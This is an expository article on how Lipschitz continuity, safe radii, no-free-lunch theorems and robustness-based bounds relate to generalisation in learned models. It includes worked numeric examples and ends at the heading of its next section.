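# Continuity and generalisation: how learned models behave under small changes in their inputs and surroundings

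## What continuity, closeness and generalisation mean for a learned model

A learned model is a function that a training procedure fits to examples, called the training data. These might be photographs paired with the name of the animal in each, stretches of text paired with the next word, or camera frames paired with the movement a human operator made in response. After training, the function maps any input of the right format to a prediction, a score or an action, and people use it on inputs that were not available during training. Generalisation is the model's accuracy on those new inputs.

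Measuring generalisation requires examples that were not used in training. If they come from the same source as the training data, the model's error rate on them estimates its error over the whole source. The generalisation gap is the difference between that error and the error on the training data. A model that memorises its training examples and guesses on all others has no training error but a very large gap.

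New cases often come from a different source than the training data, a difference called distribution shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and damaged them in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. On the clean photographs, the older network AlexNet got 43.5% wrong and the newer ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong, which is 55% of AlexNet's rate. On the damaged photographs, ResNet-50 still made, on average, 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Much of the improvement on fresh data from the same source did not carry over to the damaged photographs, so anyone who claims that a model "generalises" needs to say where the new cases come from.

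Continuity can help a learned model generalise to inputs it was not trained on. Training covers finitely many inputs, and a new input will often be close to one of them. If the model's output and the right answer both change little over short distances, a model that is right at the training input should be nearly right at the new one. This argument needs definitions of closeness, continuity and generalisation.

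### Continuity and steepness

A function f is continuous at an input x if one can hold the output as near to f(x) as one likes by staying near enough to x. Formally, for every tolerance ε above zero there is a distance δ above zero such that every input within δ of x has an output within ε of f(x). The definition sets no floor on δ, and this makes it weak. Take

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−1000x)),

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is continuous everywhere, yet it goes from 0.007 at x = −0.005 to 0.993 at x = 0.005. Anyone who measures x to the nearest hundredth cannot distinguish this curve from a sudden step. For most practical purposes the useful notion is a jump, meaning a large change in output from a small change in input, whether the function is strictly discontinuous there or only very steep. Neural networks chain together simple operations that are nearly always continuous, so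 the bare fact that a network is continuous tells one next to nothing about how it will behave.

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. A function is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where the bars stand for a chosen measure of size, usually ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works, or in other words the largest ratio of output change to input change. Taken over all inputs it is the global constant, and taken over a neighbourhood of one input it is a local constant. For a differentiable function with a single output it equals the steepest slope in the region, provided the region has no holes or dents. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the subject, give 1/4 as the constant of the standard S-curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), correcting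 a value of 1 in earlier literature. Squeezing the curve horizontally by a factor of 1,000 multiplies every slope by 1,000, so the example above has a constant of 250. "Smooth", when said of a model, will mean that the constant is small in the region under discussion.

A finite Lipschitz constant guarantees more than continuity does, but the guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. Computing a network's exact constant is intractable in general, so researchers usually bound it from above by multiplying the constants of the layers, and this product grows very fast with depth. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while capping the size of the weights throughout. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted the next token (a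 word or piece of a word) of internet text 21.2% of the time. To match the 39.4% of an unconstrained baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to rule anything out in practice. The bound also didn't describe how the model ordinarily behaved, since its largest internal value over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues recount a proof that self-attention, the operation in a transformer that lets each token use information from the others, can become arbitrarily steep as its inputs grow, so it has a finite constant only on a bounded region.

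*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) examined how far layer-by-layer bounds are from the true Lipschitz constant by calculating both an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound was the product over layers. The lower bound was the steepest slope found at any training example, since the true constant cannot be smaller than a slope the function has. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. The paper then tested a network small enough to check, which sorts points in a square into three overlapping classes. Its lower bound was 136 and its upper bound was 389, and a search over a million points across the whole square found a steepest slope of 144. The lower bound was nearly right because the network was steepest near its decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes,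 and the training points lay close to that line. This small network can't establish what happens in large ones, but it suggests that the enormous published upper bounds are a result of the method of calculation.

### Every classifier changes its label somewhere

A classifier that uses at least two labels on a connected input space has to switch between them somewhere. Suppose it computes a continuous score g and outputs "cat" when g is positive and "dog" when g is negative. If we gradually blend a photograph it labels "cat" into one it labels "dog", the score starts above zero and ends below it, so by the intermediate value theorem it passes through zero. Two images just before and just after that crossing receive different labels, even though nobody could tell them apart.

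No training method can remove this jump. Even if the score changes gradually, the label must switch directly from "cat" to "dog", unless the classifier gives every input the same label. Each pixel in a digital image takes one of 256 levels, so the jump occurs between two images that differ by one level in one pixel. The same is true of text if we measure closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. A chain of single edits connects any two messages, so if a spam filter labels the two ends differently, at least one edit in the chain changes the label.

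A classifier's label changes at its decision boundary, and the harm this does depends on where the boundary lies. A boundary that runs through blends of cat and dog does no harm, because such blends are very rare and have no right label. The problem is a boundary very close to ordinary cat photographs, since a tiny change to one of them can then make the classifier mislabel it.

### The safe radius

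A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee about how far away the boundary is. Let g be a two-class score with constant L, and let δ be a change to the input x. By the definition of L,

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

For the label to change, the score has to reach zero, which means moving by at least |g(x)|. Hence L · ‖δ‖ must be at least |g(x)|, and the label cannot change anywhere within the distance

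|g(x)| / L.

This is the safe radius. Equally confident predictions can have very different safe radii. With a score of 0.6, the radius is 0.2 when L = 3 and 0.002 when L = 300. In a 28-by-28 greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A radius of 0.2 therefore covers a change of 51 levels in a single pixel, or of nearly two levels in all 784 pixels at once. A radius of 0.002 does not cover a change of even one level in one pixel.

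With more than two classes, the score margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, replaces |g(x)|. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that the label cannot change within a safe radius equal to the score margin divided by √2 · L. The factor √2 appears because one change of input can lower the top score and raise a rival score at the same time. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. The safe radius is a lower bound on the input margin and may be much smaller.

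L on its own therefore has no bearing on a classifier's labels. Dividing the score by L brings its constant to at most 1 without changing its sign, so every label and every input margin stays the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) tested this point in *Pay attention to your loss*. They assigned random labels to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a network whose constant could not exceed 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of them. The constraint did not stop the network from memorising labels that could not have helped it classify new photographs. They also prove that practically any two-class division of the input space, however intricate its border, can be reproduced by a 1-Lipschitz score. The constraint limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary, so only the margin relative to L is informative.

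The global constant is often too pessimistic, even when it is known exactly. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Its global constant would reflect only the transitions, where few inputs fall. They instead find the largest slope within a ball of radius R around the input. Their guarantee is the smaller of R and the margin divided by that slope. It is capped at R because the classifier's output may change sharply just outside the ball.

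For the steep S-curve, bounding the slope locally gives a much larger guarantee than using the global constant. If we subtract 1/2 from the score, its sign gives the label and the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 0.1, the score is almost exactly 0.5 and the global constant is 250, so the global guarantee reaches only 0.002. In a ball of radius 0.09 around that point, which extends down to x = 0.01, the steepest slope is about 0.045. Dividing the score by that slope gives about 11, but the guarantee is capped at the ball's radius, so the label is safe out to 0.09, nine-tenths of the true distance to the boundary.

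The gap between local and global steepness is smaller in trained networks. Hein and Andriushchenko's local estimates were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For an ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the guarantee and the smallest label-changing perturbation an attack could find into three factors. They estimated that looseness in the layer-by-layer calculation accounted for nearly all of it, shrinking the guarantee about 40-fold. Using the global constant instead of the local one shrank the guarantee by a further factor of only 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local guarantee and the perturbation the attack found.

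### Worst cases, averages, and what it is that changes

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the steep S-curve has an average slope of 0.5 and a maximum of 250, so someone who samples inputs at random will probably miss the steep section that a deliberate search would find. Khromov and Singh warn against inferring the constant from the average slope, which can be far lower. It is just as unsafe to infer the average slope from the constant.

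Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction for accuracy. They define adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change that someone could tailor to the particular classifier (the altered input is called an adversarial example). Corruption robustness is average accuracy under the kinds of damage that occur in the world, weighted roughly by how often each occurs. They also measure stability under slight everyday changes, using short sequences made from each photograph. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in another the viewpoint tilts slightly from frame to frame. The score is how often the predicted label flips between frames. Because the score compares predictions only with one another, a model could do perfectly while mislabelling every frame.

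A changed input is a change to the numbers the model receives, such as noise on the pixels. A changed setting is a change in the world that leaves the task the same: a camera is tilted down two degrees, a user rephrases a question, or the floor under a robot has less friction. A small change of setting can cause a large change of input. Tilting the camera moves nearly every edge in the picture and can alter thousands of pixels. With the slippery floor, the first camera frame may be identical to the old one, and the difference appears only after the robot has moved, because in a closed loop each action affects the next input. A Lipschitz constant bounds only the effect of a changed input, so applying it to a changed setting also requires knowing how far the setting moves the input.

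Distribution shift, by contrast, is a change in how often each kind of case turns up. If a hospital begins to admit older patients, its diagnostic model's error rate may rise because difficult scans have become more common, even if every scan resembles some in the training data. No measure of smoothness around individual inputs would detect that change.

### Smooth, accurate, and smooth in truth

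Whether a model is smooth at a given input, whether it is accurate there, and whether the true answer is smooth there are three separate questions. A constant predictor, which returns the same output for every input, has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited safe radius, but it is wrong wherever the true answer differs from that output. Methods that reward smoothness drift towards constant predictors when pushed too far. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training procedure enlarges safe radii up to a size the user picks, and they note that constant functions are its best solution when that size is extremely large.

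Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example in which all three questions matter. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε, starting with negative. One classifier matches the stripes exactly, and another labels every input positive. Zhang and colleagues count a robust error whenever the classifier gives any point within ε of an input a label other than that input's true label. They divide robust error into natural error (the classifier is wrong at the input) and boundary error (it is right at the input, but its decision boundary lies within ε of it).

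| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The constant predictor scores higher on the robust measure, although it is no more accurate than a coin toss and the stripe-follower never makes a mistake. The measure assumes that the true label is constant within ε, but in this example the label changes within that distance, and the stripe-follower correctly changes its answer too. Whether labels in real tasks change like this over the distances people test is an empirical question. Faint noise surely does not change the correct label for a photograph, but inserting the word "not" into a contract does change the correct label for the contract.

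"Continuity" can also describe how models change during training or as developers build larger ones, rather than how a model's output changes with its input. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on disagreements about AI safety, contrasts a true step with a slope that only looks like one from a distance. He argues that a slope always has systems "somewhere in between", which developers could notice and study before going further. He also separates continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning effort, since an advance that is sudden by the calendar may be gradual relative to the training spent. Several readers replied that a steep slope can be equivalent to a step in practice. If a system goes from a preschooler's ability to far beyond any human's within 24 hours, the intermediate stages exist but pass before anyone can respond. Kulveit answered that whoever controls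 the training can slow it down or stop it, given oversight fast enough to catch the rise. As with the steep S-curve, the disagreement depends on the resolution at which one looks. Continuity over training or scale is independent of continuity in the input. A model may improve gradually throughout training yet have many jumps in its input at every stage, or it may acquire an ability abruptly and then apply it smoothly.

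There are three main views of how continuity in the input relates to generalisation. The first is that smoothness makes generalisation possible, since a model can learn about new inputs from finitely many examples only if the answer for each example carries over to nearby inputs. The second is that models generalise well without being smooth, as accurate networks with decision boundaries very close to ordinary inputs seem to show. The third is that the answer depends on how one measures closeness, because a model that responds erratically to small changes in pixels may be steady under small changes in what the picture shows.

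## The case that smoothness is what makes generalisation possible

Without some assumption about the task, training data carry no information about the correct labels for other inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If the training data give the right label for six kinds, four labellings of the other two remain possible. Whatever a learning algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the fourth. If the four are equally likely, its expected error on the unseen bowls is 1/2, the same as for guessing or for an algorithm that predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data.

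Larger training sets don't remove the problem. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) state in *Statistical Learning Theory* that, for any learning algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a task that some classifier solves without error but on which the algorithm's expected error is as close to 1/2 as one likes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from these theorems that every algorithm that turns data into predictions favours some labellings over others and does well only where that preference fits the task. They reject the stronger conclusion, drawn by some readers, that all learning algorithms are equally good, because it relies on treating every labelling as equally likely. That amounts to deciding each label by a separate coin toss, which makes learning impossible by assumption. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the fit between algorithm and task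 as an inner product between two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target. One vector describes the algorithm and the other describes how probable each target is once the training data are known. The algorithm generalises better when the two vectors are more closely aligned.

On the first of the three views, smoothness is the preference that fits real tasks. One example Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give of an assumption that makes learning possible is that close points tend to have similar labels. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the majority label among the k closest training examples, relies on this assumption alone. With suitable choices of k, its error approaches the lowest achievable error on any distribution as the number of examples grows to infinity. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, which hold for a fixed number of examples. Since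 the rule succeeds with unlimited data, smoothness determines how much data a learner needs.

A learner could assume something other than smoothness. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal preference for targets that have a short description. Some of those targets are as far from smooth as possible, such as the rule "an odd number of these switches are on", where flipping any one switch changes the answer. The no-free-lunch theorems show only that a learner needs some assumption, so the case for smoothness in particular has to rest on what smoothness can guarantee.

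### From a training example to its neighbours

Let t be the target, the function that gives the right answer for each input, and let f be the model. Suppose their Lipschitz constants are L_t and L_f, and that a new input x lies within distance r of a training input s. Going from x to s and back breaks the error at x into three parts:

|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − t(s)| + |t(s) − t(x)|.

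The model's output changes by at most L_f · r between x and s, and the right answer changes by at most L_t · r. The middle part is the model's error at the training input. Hence

error at x ≤ error at s + (L_f + L_t) · r.

This is the basic guarantee behind the whole view, and all three quantities on the right have to be small. A constant predictor brings L_f to zero but usually has a large error at s. A model can bring the error at s to zero by fitting the training data exactly, but if the data contain noise, L_f may then have to be large. For instance, if two training inputs are 0.01 apart and measurement noise makes their recorded answers differ by 0.5, every interpolating model has a constant of at least 50. (The "law of robustness", which a later section takes up, concerns how large a network must be to fit noisy data without becoming steep.)

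A developer can limit L_f during training, but the task determines L_t. Training examples provide a lower bound on L_t, because the target must be at least as steep as the slope between any two of them. They provide no upper bound, since the target could jump between examples. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed upper bound that the data can refute but not confirm. If the target does jump, L_t is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

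### How many examples the guarantee needs

Suppose the inputs fill a unit cube with d dimensions, both constants are 1, the model has no training error, and we want every prediction to be within 0.2 of the right answer. Then (1 + 1) · r must be at most 0.2, so every point of the cube must lie within 0.1 of a training input. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, each training input covers a small cube with sides of 0.2. Five of those fit along each side of the unit cube, so covering it takes 5^d examples, which is 5 in one dimension and about 9.8 million in ten. If we use ordinary straight-line distance instead, each training input covers a ball of radius 0.1. In ten dimensions that ball has a volume of about 2.6 × 10^−10, so covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples.

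A better algorithm could need somewhat fewer examples, but the number would still grow exponentially with the dimension. One possible target is the function whose value at each point is the distance to the nearest training input, and another is the negative of that function. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equal zero at every training input, so the training data would be the same for either target. At a point of the cube at distance h from the nearest training input, the two functions equal h and −h, so any prediction there is wrong by at least h for one of them. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 therefore requires every point to lie within 0.2 of a training input, which takes 3^d examples. This is 59,049 in ten dimensions and about 5 × 10^47 in a hundred.

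Real models learn from far less data. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and people train good classifiers on tens of thousands of such images. A bound on the target's slope is too weak an assumption to explain this, so anyone who holds that smoothness makes generalisation possible has to assume something more, usually that the target has many bounded derivatives or that the data occupy only a few dimensions.

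### Targets with many derivatives

If we know only that a target's slope is at most 1, we can use its value at one point to predict its value at distance r to within r. If we also know the slope at that point, and the slope changes slowly, we can extrapolate along a straight line with an error of order r². With b bounded derivatives, the error is of order r^b. If we tolerate an error of 0.01, we can therefore predict across a distance of about 0.01 for b = 1, 0.1 for b = 2 and 0.63 for b = 10, so a few examples can cover a wide region if the target is smooth enough.

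In 1982 Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established how fast the error can fall when a learner has n noisy examples of a target with b derivatives in d dimensions. The squared error of the best method shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

"Best" here means that some method attains this rate and no method achieves a faster one for all such targets. At this rate, halving the squared error takes 2^((2b+d)/(2b)) times as much data. The table lists this factor alongside the number of examples the covering argument requires.

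| Dimensions | Examples to cover the cube | More data to halve squared error, b = 1 | More data to halve squared error, b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 64 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 8 × 10^69 | 2^51 times, or about 2 × 10^15 | 4 times |
| 784 | 10^548 | 2 × 10^118 times | 460 times |

In 100 dimensions, Stone's rate is hopelessly slow with one derivative and looks practical with fifty, but it only describes how fast the error falls once n is large enough, and it leaves out a constant factor that can be enormous. A standard way to exploit 50 derivatives is to fit a polynomial of degree 49 around each point. In 100 variables such a polynomial has about 7 × 10^39 coefficients, more than anyone will ever have enough data to estimate. The size of the derivatives matters too. The steep S-curve 1/(1 + exp(−1000x)) has infinitely many derivatives,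 but each is larger than the last by a factor of roughly 1,000, so they help little when the samples are a hundredth apart.

There is little evidence that real targets are this smooth. Physics gives some reason to expect it of certain quantities, such as the energy of a molecule as its atoms move, but there is no comparable reason to expect it of whether a photograph shows a cat. Data can't settle the question either, because some infinitely differentiable function passes through any finite set of examples with distinct inputs, and so does some function that is continuous nowhere.

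### Data that occupy few dimensions

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Photographs of one rigid object under fixed lighting have perhaps a million pixels each, but they vary only with the camera's position and orientation, which take three numbers each to describe. The photographs therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a million-dimensional space. Covering this surface at the same tolerance takes about 5^6, or 15,625, examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the surface's size and curvature. For b = 1, halving the squared error takes 16 times as much data, however many pixels the camera has.

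The camera example is better evidence for the hypothesis than the common observation that a grid of random pixels practically never looks like a photograph. In the camera example, we can identify and count what varies. The observation about random pixels shows only that photographs take up a tiny fraction of the space, and a tiny region can still have as many dimensions as the whole space. In 784 dimensions, for example, a cube with sides of one half has only 2^−784 of the volume of the unit cube, but it is still 784-dimensional.

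Low dimension probably helps a great deal to make learning possible, but even with a bound on the slope it does not account for what image classifiers achieve. By the same counting, at a tolerance of 0.2 and with constants of 1, ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images are enough to cover eight dimensions, which take 390,625 examples, but not nine, which take 1,953,125. Adding a second rigid object that moves independently of the first raises the number of dimensions from six to twelve, and ImageNet contains 1,000 kinds of object in varied scenes. Low dimension helps more if the target also has a few derivatives. On a twelve-dimensional surface, halving the squared error takes 16 times as much data for a target with two derivatives, compared with 128 times for a target with one.

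The guarantee also applies only along the surface on which the examples lie. The examples constrain how the model changes along this surface, but not how steeply it changes in directions that leave it. An arbitrary small change to the pixels of a photograph will almost always leave the surface.

### Counting cells

The covering argument requires a training example near every possible input. That is more than is needed to bound the average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, because regions where those inputs rarely fall contribute little to the average. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010; journal version 2012) builds a guarantee on this observation.

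They divide the space of labelled examples into K cells before looking at the data. A labelled example is an input together with its right label, so two examples with different labels can belong to different cells even if their inputs are identical. The loss is a number between 0 and M that measures how bad a prediction is. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and any other example share a cell, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. (This "robustness" concerns the loss and allows a slight change in it, so it is a different property from keeping the correct label under every small change.) Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, the average loss on the source and the average loss on the training data differ by at most

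ε + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The proof starts with the case where each cell holds exactly the same share of the training data as of the source. We can then pair every new example with training examples in its own cell. The losses in each pair differ by at most ε, so the averages do too. The shares will not usually match exactly, but a standard inequality about random counts shows that the mismatches, summed over all cells, are at most the square root above, with probability 1 − δ. No loss exceeds M, so the mismatches can change the average by at most M times that sum. This term also accounts for the cells that received no training examples.

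With 10,000 cells, ImageNet's 1,281,167 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is about 0.10. In general, bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 139 examples per cell.

Xu and Mannor's first example is a classifier with a large input margin, meaning that no training input lies closer than γ to the decision boundary. If the cells are narrower than γ and each contains only one label, any example in the same cell as a training example gets the same prediction and has the same correct label. The two losses are then equal, so ε is zero.

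The bound contains no counterpart of L_t, which is surprising because the basic guarantee was useless without it. The number of examples per cell takes its place. If the right label varied within a small region of inputs, over a hundred examples from that region would include both labels. A classifier with a large margin gives them all the same prediction, so it would get some wrong, which would raise its training error. This also explains how a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 could memorise random labels, as described earlier, without contradicting the theorem. When each cell holds many examples, no classifier can fit random labels and keep a large margin.

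The bound is weak because K, the number of cells, grows exponentially with dimension, for the same reason that the number of covering examples does. A blog post on the theorem, *how to generalize algorithmically* (2018), calls the framework "very pretty" but the bound "pretty weak" in any situation of interest. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi et al., 2022) greatly reduces the dependence on K by replacing it with the number of cells that contain training data, leaving K itself only inside a logarithm. If the manifold hypothesis is correct and the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, they occupy few cells, so the bound improves even if nobody knows where the surface is.

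Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker kind of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation, and they conclude that robustness is a fundamental property of any algorithm that works. The theorem does not show that a model has to be smooth, because the weaker property compares the average loss on the training sample with the average loss on typical fresh samples. This comparison does not depend on which inputs are close to each other, and it is close to restating what generalisation is.

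### Average steepness and local constants

A second weakness is that ε is a worst case over every cell with training data in it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a single cell that contains a training example the model gets right and a possible example it gets wrong makes ε equal to 1, and the bound then exceeds any possible error rate. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, prove that whenever the classes overlap, this happens even to the best possible classifier, whatever cells are chosen. They replace the worst case with averages and test the new bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 cells. The table gives their bounds for three of the networks, where any value above 1 is useless.

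| Network | Actual error | Worst change in any cell | Worst change in each cell, averaged over cells | Average change in each cell, averaged over cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 0.239 | 1.431 | 1.430 | 0.743 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 |

Averaging over cells barely tightens the bound if each cell contributes its worst case, because with about 128 training images per cell, nearly every cell probably contains both successes and failures. The bound becomes informative only when it uses the average change in loss within a cell. It is then tighter for models whose loss usually changes little between neighbouring examples, even if there are exceptions.

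Than and colleagues estimated the changes from 50,000 labelled images that the networks had not trained on, and anyone with such images can measure the error directly. Both the better bound (−0.979) and the useless one (−0.967) correlate strongly with accuracy across the 20 networks, so the correlation is not evidence for the role of average steepness.

A 2025 extension states the result in terms of Lipschitz constants. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, bounds the average loss on new inputs by the training loss, plus a term for the random mismatch between cells, plus

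Σ (n_i / n) · λ_i · L_i.

Here n_i is the number of training examples in cell i, λ_i is the average distance between a training example and a new one in that cell, and L_i is the local Lipschitz constant of the loss there. The product λ_i · L_i bounds the average change in loss between the two examples. Suppose λ_i is 0.1 everywhere, and 99% of the training data fall in cells where L_i is 1 and 1% in cells where it is 50. The sum is then 0.099 + 0.05, or about 0.15. Using the largest L_i everywhere would give 5. The extension therefore suits the ideal robust classifier that Hein and Andriushchenko describe, as long as few inputs fall in its steep transitions.

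Than adds that the loss may even be discontinuous, as long as new inputs have zero probability of landing exactly on a discontinuity. However, the loss still needs a finite constant within each remaining cell, so the cell edges have to line up with the discontinuities. One has to choose the cells before training, but a classifier's decision boundary depends on the training data. If the boundary crosses a cell, the error rate has no finite constant there, and one has to fall back on the average change.

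The view now requires only that the loss changes little, on average, over the distances that separate new inputs from training examples, and only in the regions where inputs fall. This is much more plausible than the claim that models must be smooth.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

The results about cells assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Smoothness also gives a guarantee when the distribution shifts, if we know how far it has moved. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) measures how far a new distribution Q is from the old one P. If P is a pile of sand that we want to reshape into Q, W(P, Q) is the smallest average distance the grains have to travel. Formally, it is the minimum average of ‖x − y‖ over all ways of pairing inputs x from P with inputs y from Q.

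Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss at x, and suppose that it has a Lipschitz constant of L. For every pair, ℓ(y) − ℓ(x) is at most L · ‖x − y‖. Averaging over all pairs gives the difference between the average loss on Q and the average loss on P, and the best pairing gives the tightest limit:

|average loss on Q − average loss on P| ≤ L · W(P, Q).

If the loss is the absolute error |f(x) − t(x)|, then L is at most L_f + L_t, the same sum as in the basic guarantee. If both constants are 1, L is at most 2. A shift of 0.05 can change the average loss by at most 0.1, so a model with an average error of 0.08 on the old inputs has an average error of at most 0.18 on the new ones.

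A shift of 0.05 might mean that every input has moved by 0.05, or that one input in twenty has moved by 1. The second case is like the earlier example of the hospital that begins to admit older patients. The bound covers both cases, but in the second the constant has to hold over a distance of 1, so a constant that holds only near each training example is not enough.

The bound fails if the labelling rule changes, whether or not the inputs change too. Suppose a company trains a model to flag expense claims above £100 and then lowers the limit to £50. Employees submit the same claims as before, so W(P, Q) is zero and the bound implies that the loss stays the same. Yet the model now gets every claim between £50 and £100 wrong. The derivation used one loss function for both distributions, and changing the rule changes the loss function. For absolute error, we can repair the bound by adding the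 average of |t_new(x) − t_old(x)| over the new inputs, but estimating that average requires some labels from the new setting.

Even without a change of rule, W(P, Q) is hard to measure in many dimensions. If we draw two samples of a million points each from the same uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube, a typical point in one is about 0.2 from its nearest neighbour in the other, in straight-line distance. The measured distance between the samples is therefore at least about 0.2, although nothing has shifted. A true shift of 0.05 would be very hard to detect against that background. As Than recounts, Hou and colleagues used the same kind of transport argument to bound the gap between a training sample and the distribution it came from, and their bound again includes a number of cells that can grow exponentially with dimension.

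### Smoothness as a limit on what a model can fit

Another line of theory starts from the whole set of functions that a training procedure could return. A good fit to the training data is evidence that the model has found something real, but it is weak evidence if the set is rich enough to fit any labels. Rademacher complexity measures this richness. Each training input is given a label of +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the function in the set whose outputs agree best with those labels is scored by the average product of output and label. The complexity is the mean of this score over many rounds of tosses. With high probability, the generalisation gap is at most twice the complexity of the set (after applying the loss to each function) plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

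Luo and colleagues explain that applying a loss to every function multiplies the complexity by at most the loss's Lipschitz constant. The functions' own Lipschitz constants also affect the complexity, because a function with a small constant cannot swing from +1 to −1 between two close inputs with opposite coin tosses. How much this helps depends on how close the inputs are. For n inputs spread over a d-dimensional cube, the typical spacing is about n^(−1/d), and for d above 2 the complexity of the set of all functions with constant L is of the order of L · n^(−1/d). With a million inputs in 100 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is still 0.87, so even functions with a small constant can match the coin tosses quite well. Luo and colleagues also derive a bound proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but it does not include the sample size, so it cannot explain why more data help.

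The input dimension can drop out of the bound if smoothness is combined with a restriction on the form of the function. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the classic case of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. If all data lie within a ball of radius R and the boundary stays at least ρ away from every training point, the VC dimension is essentially at most 4R²/ρ² + 1. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.1 that is 401, whether the inputs have a thousand dimensions or a million. If we scale the linear score so that it is at least 1 in size at every training point, then ρ is at least 1/L, where L is the score's Lipschitz constant, and the limit becomes 4R²L² + 1. A small Lipschitz constant therefore replaces the exponential number of examples with a manageable one,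 but only because the function is also linear.

Extending this to deep networks usually means using the layer-by-layer bound on L. Than reports that this bound can reach about 10^50 for ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, reduce the bound by a factor of about 10^25 in the same kind of network, which would still leave about 10^25. Many measures of this kind also fail to track the accuracy of real networks.

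### Changing the input and changing the training set

Algorithmic stability is easy to confuse with smoothness, but it concerns how the trained model changes when one training example changes, rather than how a fixed model's prediction changes when its input changes. Xu and Mannor distinguish stability from their own notion of robustness in the same way.

Stability also leads to generalisation. Let β be the most that the loss on any example can change when we replace one training example with another. Suppose we replace a training example z with a fresh example z′ from the same source and retrain. Since z is now a fresh example for the retrained model, that model's expected loss on z equals the original model's expected loss on z′. The two models' losses on z differ by at most β, so the original model's expected losses on training examples and on fresh examples also differ by at most β. This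 argument doesn't require a distance between inputs.

Smoothness and stability can each hold without the other. For example, an algorithm for two-class problems might give every input the label of the first training example. The resulting model is smooth because it is constant, but the algorithm is unstable because replacing that one example can reverse every prediction. The model's training error is still a good estimate of its error on new inputs, because the algorithm can return only two models.

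An algorithm could ignore the training data and always return a rule that was chosen in advance and jumps at thousands of places. Replacing a training example changes nothing, so β is zero. The rule may well be useless, but if it is 95% accurate on a large set of examples, it will be about 95% accurate on new inputs from the same source, however many jumps it has.

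## The case that models generalise without being smooth

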